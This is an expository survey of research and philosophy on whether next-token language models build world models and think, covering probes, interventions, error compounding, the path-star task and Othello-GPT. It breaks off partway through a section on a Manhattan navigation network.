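# World models, thought and selection in systems that write text one token at a time

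## How a language model produces text, and what is being asked about it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they write everything from one-word answers to long programs by adding one piece at a time. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such a system can contain. Some hold that it stores only statistics about which words tend to follow which. Others think it can build a model of the world that the text describes, and that some of what happens between question and answer counts as thinking. A related question is which part of the system comes up with possible continuations, and which part, if any, picks the good ones.

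### The generation loop

The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

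Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Poland is". The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. It then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "capital" and "Poland". Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Every component reads from it and adds its own output to it. After layer $\ell$ the stream holds

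$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector from the initial lookup and each term in the sum is what one layer's attention or MLP contributed. (The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers.) No layer erases the stream, though a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

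$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary contained only "Warsaw", "Kraków" and "a", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. One run through all the layers, from lookup to distribution, is called a forward pass.

A short program outside the network, called the sampler, then draws one token from the distribution, and its settings determine how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The program appends the token to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes this procedure as two lines of code that append a sampled token until done. The only new information each pass receives from the one before is the token just drawn. In practice the software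 also keeps intermediate vectors from earlier positions to save time, but recomputing them from the text would give the same values.

Training determines the distribution. In pretraining, a program runs the network on existing text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set what each layer computes, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. A network with only this training is called a base model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, and either a test program or a second network that imitates human ratings scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring texts more probable. The model generates text through the same loop after either kind of training.

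### What counts as a world model

A road map models a country in a fairly exact sense: dots that lie close together on the paper stand for towns that lie close together on the ground. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this a structural correspondence. It requires a relation $V$ among the internal items, a relation $H$ among things in the world, and a mapping $f$ from items to things such that

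$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

for every pair of items. Nothing here says that $V$ has to be a spatial relation, or even the same sort of relation as $H$.

Correspondence alone is too weak a condition, because given enough items, someone can always define a relation among them that mirrors whatever they like. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under some mapping, to the mountains and rivers of India, though nobody could navigate by them. So there must be a second condition, that the system uses the correspondence.

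Two of Shea's animal cases show the difference. Rats have "place cells", neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. Before a rat sets off towards food, its place cells often fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences, with a shorter sequence representing a shorter route. The relation between the cells therefore affects where the rat goes. Vervet monkeys, by contrast, have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We can define a relation among the three calls that matches how high off the ground each predator usually is, but a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the others, so this relation doesn't affect what the monkey does.

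Williams applies this to language models and splits "use" into two requirements, causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relation. For example, slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance means that the system does its task better the more closely its internal structure matches the domain in question, rather than another domain with a similar structure.

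That last clause matters a great deal for a system whose inputs and outputs are all text. The ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" already mirror relations between the colours, so a model's internal arrangement of colours could be a by-product of tracking word use. Williams proposes a test to distinguish the two. "Sydney" probably appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, so an experimenter could adjust a network's internal geometry towards the real pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the pairs that appear together most often in text, and see which adjustment improves performance more. What counts as good performance depends on how the model was trained. If Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków tomorrow, answering "Warsaw" would still count as a success for a base model, whose training rewarded only probable text. On Williams's account, it would count as a failure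 for a model whose later training had selected for true answers.

A world model is an internal representation whose structure matches that of some domain and which the system uses to predict or act. This standard is modest, since the system must represent how things stand but need not simulate what would happen under different actions. Good behaviour alone can't show that a system has a world model, because the definition concerns what is inside the system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and few people would say that such a program had a model of the game.

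Li and colleagues also rule out two trivial cases. In the first, an equally simple calculation could recover the state of the world directly from the input, so the network hasn't learned anything by representing it. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography. In the second, the task is to report the state of the world, as when a network labels reviews as positive or negative, so it is no surprise that the network represents that state internally.

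### Reading a network and editing it

Researchers look for the match with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. They test for use with interventions, which change those activations while the network runs to see whether the output also changes.

In a 2017 experiment that Li and colleagues use as their running example, Alec Radford and coworkers both read a value inside a network and set it themselves. The network, an older type than the transformer, was trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's group found a single neuron whose value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased as accurately as the best sentiment classifiers of the day. Reading that one value is about as simple as a probe can be. When they then held the neuron at zero while the network wrote, human readers judged the reviews negative,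 and when they held it at one, readers judged them positive. The neuron affects the tone of what the network writes, but it doesn't determine which character comes next, so it is far from a complete account of the network.

Without the second half, the finding would have been much weaker. The activations at some layer could have two parts, one containing a perfect map of the domain and the other containing everything that later layers read. A probe would find the map with excellent accuracy, and the experimenter couldn't tell from this that the later layers ignore it. The network's training is over before the probe's begins, and the two learn separately, as Yonatan Belinkov stressed in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

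Barez and colleagues describe other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A powerful probe may also compute the property from other information in the activations. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and count only the original probe's accuracy above that baseline.

Real networks show these gaps between reading and use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions that held the objects, yet swapping in activations from another image at those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swaps flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count. So a failed probe doesn't show that a representation is unused, either.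 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into separate features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than deleting an equal number that only the probe relied on.

Deletion has a simple geometry. If a probe reads a property along direction $w$, the experimenter subtracts from the activation $h$ whatever part of it lies along $w$:

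$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, so the first coordinate becomes zero and the second does not change. The main alternative is patching, in which the experimenter copies part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first run's output.

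Interventions can mislead too. If deleting information changes nothing, the network may hold the same information somewhere else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews earlier findings that an edit can leave recoverable traces of its target, or can mostly damage other properties correlated with the target. An edit is most convincing when it shifts the output in the specific direction the experimenter predicted, since general damage seldom does that. The same standard applies to newer tools such as the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an internal state makes the model likely to say.

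### Two senses of thinking

Shea defines thinking as the processing of mental representations. This includes working out how much pasta to cook from the number of guests and 150 grams each, as well as the unnoticed adjustments that keep a pedestrian from bumping into people. Deliberate thought is a narrower category, in which the thinker reasons through intermediate results that they can hold, reuse and report, like the number of guests in the pasta calculation. A language model might do this in writing, where each result becomes part of the input to the next pass, or within its layers, without writing the results out.

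A higher-order thought is a thought about one of the thinker's own mental states. For example, "I am unsure how many people are coming" is a higher-order thought, while "Four people need 600 grams" is a thought about pasta. The term belongs to the philosopher David Rosenthal (2026), who describes such a thought in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* as a thought that one is in a given state, and adds that it is rarely conscious itself. He distinguishes it from metacognition, the capacity to monitor and assess what one knows. People sometimes drop a problem and the solution comes to them later. Rosenthal infers that something must have monitored the steps for relevance, although the person was unaware of those steps.

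This standard is hard to apply to language models. The sentence "I'm not sure" is weak evidence of a higher-order thought, since people often write it and a good predictor of text will write it too. Even well-judged confidence might show only metacognition, whereas a higher-order thought would need one internal state that represents another.

Rosenthal himself wants to explain consciousness. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable higher-order thought about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* makes clear, philosophers deeply disagree about whether this explains phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be in a state. Whether a network represents its own states is a separate question, and interventions can provide evidence about it without anyone having settled what it takes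 to feel something.

### Proposing and choosing

A generator is whatever proposes candidate tokens or texts. A controller is whatever chooses among them or steers which ones the generator proposes. These are roles, and one part can play both. If rats do plan with their place cells, one array of neurons both lays out the possible routes and favours the shortest. Shea thinks this search would probably run across the whole array at once.

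McGoldrick illustrates the difference with two imaginary chess programs that each output one move at a time. One has studied grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The other has explored every possible game and plays the move with the best chance of winning. McGoldrick argues that reinforcement learning makes "next-token predictor" the wrong description of today's models, because they too have learned from the outcomes of their own attempts. The analogy clarifies what training rewards but is less helpful for understanding what happens as the model writes. A network could compare alternatives as it runs, or it could merely have habits left by earlier selection, and a correct answer would look the same in either case.

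There are four places where a choice can occur:

- Inside the forward pass. Several continuations may be represented at once, and later layers may strengthen one and suppress the rest before any probabilities come out.
- At the draw. The sampler picks one token, and it has nothing to go on except the probabilities and its settings.
- Among finished outputs. The system writes several complete answers, and a verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, judges them so that the system can keep the best.
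- In training. Rewards favour some of the model's texts over others, and the change in weights makes texts like the winners more probable from then on, with no further comparison needed when the model runs.

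## What predicting the next token requires and what it allows

The generation loop never goes back to change a token, but a language model can still, in principle, take account of how a sentence will end when it starts one. This possibility follows from probability theory, which doesn't settle how much trained networks actually do this.

### The chain rule

Take any text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The chain rule of probability gives

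$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the first $t$ tokens divided by the probability of the first $t-1$. When we multiply the factors, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text.

Whatever process produced a collection of texts, some next-token predictor produces the same texts with the same probabilities. This holds even if the writers started from the last line or revised for a year. Suppose a poet writes "red rose" 30% of the time, "red wine" 20% and "white wine" 50%. The first word is then "red" half the time, and "rose" follows "red" in 60% of cases. Drawing one word at a time therefore produces "red rose" with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, which matches the poet. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this argument the most tempting defence of next-token prediction.

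Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Thinking into the Future* that left to right is only one possible order. A system could predict the last token first and work backwards, and the product of the probabilities would be the same, but the individual predictions can be much easier in one order than in another. The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that a network of a given size can compute them or that training will find them.

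### Why exact prediction involves the future

Imagine a source that starts lines with A or B equally often. An editor then keeps only the lines that end well, which are 80% of the A lines and 20% of the B lines. Out of 100 drafts, 40 A lines and 10 B lines survive. For the edited text, the correct probability that a line starts with A is therefore

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

The source itself doesn't favour A. The 0.8 comes entirely from how the lines turn out later, so a predictor that gets the first token right has to represent the odds of future success.

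In this small case, a program could get the number by counting first letters in the edited text, without computing anything about endings. Counting stops working when every line starts from a new situation. If each line is a proof of a different theorem and A and B are two ways to begin, the predictor has to estimate from the theorem which beginning is more likely to lead to a finished proof. Experiments on planning can test whether trained networks make such estimates.

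*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. An energy-based model assigns a score $R$ to a complete text and makes the text's probability proportional to $e^{R}$. The score can depend on anything in the text, including its ending. Computing the probability requires dividing by the sum of $e^{R}$ over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens.

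Blondel and colleagues prove that every such model has a counterpart that writes one token at a time and gives each text the same probability. After the text so far, $s$, the counterpart's score for the next token $y$ is

$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s') = \log \sum_{y'} e^{q(s', y')}$$

Here $r$ is the token's contribution to the total score, and $s \oplus y$ is the text with $y$ added. $V$ is the value of the future, which adds up, in logarithmic form, the scores of all possible continuations of the text. A token that ends the text has no $V$ term. In the editor's case, $r$ is $\log 0.5$ for both letters, while $V$ is $\log 0.8$ after A and $\log 0.2$ after B. Adding $r$ and $V$ gives scores of $\log 0.4$ for A and $\log 0.1$ for B, which softmax turns into 0.8 and 0.2.

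Computing $V$ directly would require the same infeasible sum over possible continuations. Training avoids this sum because the same distribution minimizes both the next-token loss and the whole-text loss on example texts. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the result as a sampler that uses learned probabilities in place of intractable ones. Blondel's group tested the equivalence on synthetic languages small enough to compute the full sum, and the next-token and whole-text models converged to the same loss.

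The proof treats $q$ as a table with a freely adjustable entry for every context. A real network has to compute the entries from shared weights, and Blondel and colleagues point out that it must therefore both score the token itself and work out the value of the future from the past alone. They also show that when learning is imperfect, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most $2T$ times the largest error in any next-token score, where $T$ is the maximum length. So next-token prediction is compatible with looking ahead, but the theorem doesn't establish how well any particular model does it.

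### Keeping track of a hidden state

Good prediction also depends on working out the current state of the process that produces the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random digit. The source has three hidden states, one for each step, and a reader has to infer the current step from the digits alone.

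The reader's belief state is a list $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After a new token $x$, the ideal update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ writes $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reader joins at an unknown point and sees "01". Only one alignment fits, so the random digit must come next. If the reader sees "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The prediction is 50–50 in both cases. But if the next digit turns out to be 0, the digit after "010" must be 0, while the digit after "100" must be 1. A reader who had kept only the 50–50 prediction could not tell which of these comes next.

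This argument applies most directly to a network that carries everything forward in a single internal state. A transformer can access earlier positions directly. Shai's group acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, so they trained some and examined their internal workings.

One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For Mess3, the ideal reader's beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers computed the ideal belief for every input and fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the fractal too. It was still visible when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but the mapped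 points collapsed to a single point when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

Another source, RRXOR, produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Its ideal reader moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). A network that represented only its next prediction would have merged the belief states that share probabilities. No single layer held the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine all layers to recover it.

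These results are strong, but the systems were very small, with at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues got the results by reading activations and did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like the formula. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the activations match the structure of the beliefs than that the network uses this structure.

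*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces two ways that training on the next token can build features the next token doesn't need. First, when a later position uses information from an earlier one through attention, the later position's prediction error also adjusts what the network computes at the earlier one. The researchers call this pre-caching. Second, the network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others. In one toy task, a two-layer network had to find which tokens most often followed "A" in a random string and then write them. Networks failed to learn the task when the researchers blocked pre-caching, because the first layer then got no training signal for marking which tokens came after an "A".

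### From hidden states to concepts

Ordinary text has no known list of hidden states. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, ask what prediction would recover if hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generated the text. They write the next-token probability as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

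where $x$ is the context, $y$ the next token and $c$ a complete setting of all the concepts. A language model produces its own version of $p(y \mid x)$ by comparing its final internal vector $f(x)$ with a stored vector for each token. If the two versions agree, then under certain conditions

$$f(x) \approx A \left[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\right]_i + b$$

The bracket lists the log probability of every concept setting $c_i$ given the context (the log posterior). The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all contexts, so the model's vector is approximately a linear mixture of these log probabilities. This would help explain why simple linear probes often work, and why adding a fixed vector to the activations can change one property of the output.

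The proof depends heavily on its conditions. The concepts must be discrete, and the context must influence the next token only through them. The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts. The stored token vectors must be varied enough to span the model's internal space, and swapping one of the tokens in the proof for another must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. The proof also assumes enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and training that reaches the true distribution.

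Liu and colleagues ran simulations with known concepts and found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts better when the observed data determined them more precisely, as the theory predicts. They also tested models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families on 27 sets of word pairs, where the words in each pair differ in a single concept. A classifier for one concept aligned much more closely with that concept's direction than with the other 26. Some of this alignment was likely anyway, because the researchers derived the classifiers and directions from the same pairs.

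The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can unmix the concepts. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear transformation invertible, but $A$ has one column for every setting of the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts give more than a million settings, while a typical model's vector has only a few thousand numbers, and a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse. The theorem also doesn't establish that the hidden causes of real text are the concepts people would name.

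### Do errors compound?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that writing one token at a time is hopeless for long answers. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text off every path to a correct answer. If $e$ is the same at every step, whatever came before, and no later token can repair the damage, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, this is about 0.7%. Halving $e$ through better training only doubles the length at which the odds get this bad. LeCun made the argument in 2023 and was still calling such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

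The algebra of the error-compounding argument is correct, as Miranda (2026) says in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but its conclusion depends on whether real errors are independent and impossible to correct.

The share of answers with no errors depends heavily on whether token errors are independent. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten, gets 10% of the tokens wrong in those answers, and makes no mistakes in the others. Its average error rate is 1% per token, yet 90% of its 500-token answers are perfect. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

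Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that tokens differ in importance. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend heavily on distant context, and propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

with $k$ key tokens, which have a high error rate, and $n-k$ others, whose error rate falls towards zero as context builds up. This is less of an escape than it looks. If the same five expected errors in 500 tokens all fall on 45 key tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is about 0.5%, slightly worse than before. The formula gives a gentler decline only if $k$ grows more slowly than the text, and a steady 9% would mean that it doesn't. Arbuzov and colleagues present slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities together on one benchmark.

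A better objection to LeCun's argument is that a model can recover from its errors. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of knocking the text off course, and once it is off course, each further token has a 5% chance of bringing it back. The probability that the text is on course then levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%, however long the text gets. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) sides with LeCun and calls the inability to roll back an early error the main structural weakness of these models. The loop can't delete a token, but the model can write "that's wrong, since 7 × 8 is 56" and continue from the corrected value, so that the earlier slip doesn't affect the final answer.

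How often this happens depends on training. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, argue that models trained only on given text never learn to handle their own errors, whereas training on their own outputs addresses those errors. LeCun's formula therefore applies to a system whose errors are independent and permanent. It doesn't establish that language models are such systems, though the objections to it don't guarantee any success rate for long answers either.

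### A puzzle that training on given text fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the compounding argument leaves out a deeper problem. The argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes only occasional errors, which an outside program could catch and then backtrack. They looked for a task where the model never learns to predict the next token well.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the centre and a goal at the tip of one path. It has to write the nodes in order from centre to goal. Only the first step is hard, because every later node has just one link leading outward. An easy solution is to start at the goal, follow the links back to the centre and write the result in reverse.

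The difficulty comes from teacher forcing, the usual way of training on existing text. The network predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, not from its own guesses. In the star task, it sees the correct first node while learning to predict the second. It can get the second node right by looking up the first node's only outgoing link, and it can get each later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

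That leaves only the first node from which the model can learn the real solution, and learning from it is hard. The prediction is right only if every step of the backward trace is right, so a partly correct method brings no improvement. If each of five steps had ten candidate operations, training would have to find one combination among 100,000 with no indication that it was getting closer.

The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers (including GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, a different type of network, on up to 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first node, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

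Two changes to the training helped. The first was to write the target path backwards, from goal to centre. Each step then became a simple lookup, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. The second was to replace the true path in the input with meaningless placeholder tokens and make the model predict all the nodes at once. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs they learned a solution that worked on new examples.

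Later work has debated what failed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) re-examined the task and the explanation based on teacher forcing. Blondel and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of minimising the next-token loss, not to the loss itself. On new graphs with five paths, guessing the first node gives an average loss of $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, while the real solution gives a loss of zero. This is compatible with the experiments, because training can fail to find the solution with the lowest loss. Noci and colleagues, including Bachmann, responded with a training method called latent lookahead, which is meant to overcome the need to commit to a single choice at every step.

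It is unclear how far the failure extends beyond such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it could also affect stories, where a writer may need to decide on the backstory before the conflict it later resolves, but they didn't test this.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the common assumption that a system trained to predict human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8051, 83, 97". The page's author picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor reading from left to right sees 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are large enough, factoring their product is practically impossible, even though multiplying them is still easy.

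Yudkowsky makes the same point about less contrived text. A scientific paper reports results its authors learned from an experiment, but a predictor has to anticipate those results. Predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing a good deal about them, even though they make it without trying. The theory behind the belief-state experiments makes the point precise. RRXOR needs only five hidden states to generate its bits, but an ideal predictor has to distinguish 36 beliefs about those states.

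None of this shows that a trained model succeeds at the hard cases. A network that can't factor large numbers will spread its probability over many candidates and have a higher loss as a result. Readers who replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected particularly to Yudkowsky's claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". They noted that the best possible score on a task reveals little about what a limited system will achieve. They also objected that a fact about the training task can't establish whether the trained system is a "predictor" or an "imitator" inside. The argument does answer the claim of a ceiling at human ability, because better prediction keeps lowering the loss beyond what any human could achieve.

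### The objective and the content of thought

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes a training task from what it produces. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation is thinking about the equation. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly shaped the network's internal workings, but those workings needn't be about predicting tokens.

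Alexander's example is deciding when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which is itself a next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model represents the relevant character counts along curved paths in a six-dimensional space and compares them by what amounts to rotating one curve against another. Training produced this method because it works, although the instruction to predict the next token doesn't specify it.

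Alexander also claims that people are predictors in the same sense. That claim depends on predictive coding, the theory that brains learn by constantly predicting their next sensations. One reader replied to Astral Codex Ten that people also evaluate what they produce. The narrower point about models doesn't depend on how brains work. If an objective doesn't determine the content of what it produces, "it only predicts the next token" is a bad argument that a model can't think. For the same reason, success at prediction doesn't prove that a model can think.

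## World models in networks trained on games and maps

Researchers can write down the exact state of a board game or a journey through a street map, so they can check the results of probes and interventions against the true board or location. This makes networks that learn only from lists of moves good test cases. These networks mostly learn by predicting the next token, as a base model does, but their training data contain no ordinary language.

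### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change squares on the far side of the board, so working out the current position from a list of moves takes some effort.

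In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token, such as "E3", and the network started with no information about the rules or which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't account for this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

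Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than linear probes on an untrained network. Slightly more powerful probes, with one hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe read a position with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves in the edited position. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the adjustment. Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, reports that the edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach. Such positions never occur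 in training, so remembered statistics about them can't explain the result.

The linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The same activation represents a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn, so a linear probe for "black" gets contradictory examples on alternate moves. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for those trained on "black", "white" and "empty".

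The new labels also made editing much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w_{\text{mine}}$ is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This produced 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method did. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction produced 0.02 errors per position.

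Similar evidence came from chess. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained language models on chess games and argued that they develop a model of the board consistent with the real one, according to *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026).

### A board or a bag of rules?

Karvonen also co-wrote a 2024 post arguing that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules with no coherent model behind them. One such rule might be that C3 is a legal move if it is empty, D4 holds an opponent's disc and E5 holds one of the player's own. With enough rules like this, a network could cover most of the game without a general procedure for tracing lines of discs.

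Rules of this kind take the contents of squares as input, so they are compatible with an internal board, but they suggest that the network doesn't always work out the whole board before deriving its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors per position. The most likely explanation is that the network uses both the board and some shortcuts.

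*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can use the board for new tasks. The researchers gave every Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks briefly on a few labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. Othello networks trained to output the whole board often produced boards with some squares wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves.

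So these networks seem to group positions by which moves are possible next. This is evidence against their having a representation of the board that they can readily use for any purpose. It doesn't contradict the editing results, because the edits test what the networks use to predict moves, while the random labels test how they learn something new.

### The Manhattan taxi network

Navigation is harder than predicting legal moves because a route should also end in the right place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes through it. Each route listed an origin, a destination and then compass directions such as "N", "NW" and "E". Some networks learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes, but the most successful one, with 1.5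 billion weights, learned from random walks. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and about 99% of its complete routes followed only real streets.

Vafa and colleagues argued that such scores can be very misleading. They imagined a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full until late in the game.

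They therefore tested whole sequences. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other. The random-walk network met this standard, which they called sequence compression, only about half the time. In a detour test, they replaced three-quarters of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and only 51% of the routes remained valid.

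The researchers also tried to reconstruct a street map from the network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but the map still contained streets running in impossible directions and long flyovers across other streets. Random errors don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real street map.

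### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. They began by averaging its activations over many visits to each intersection $v$ and subtracting the overall average:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

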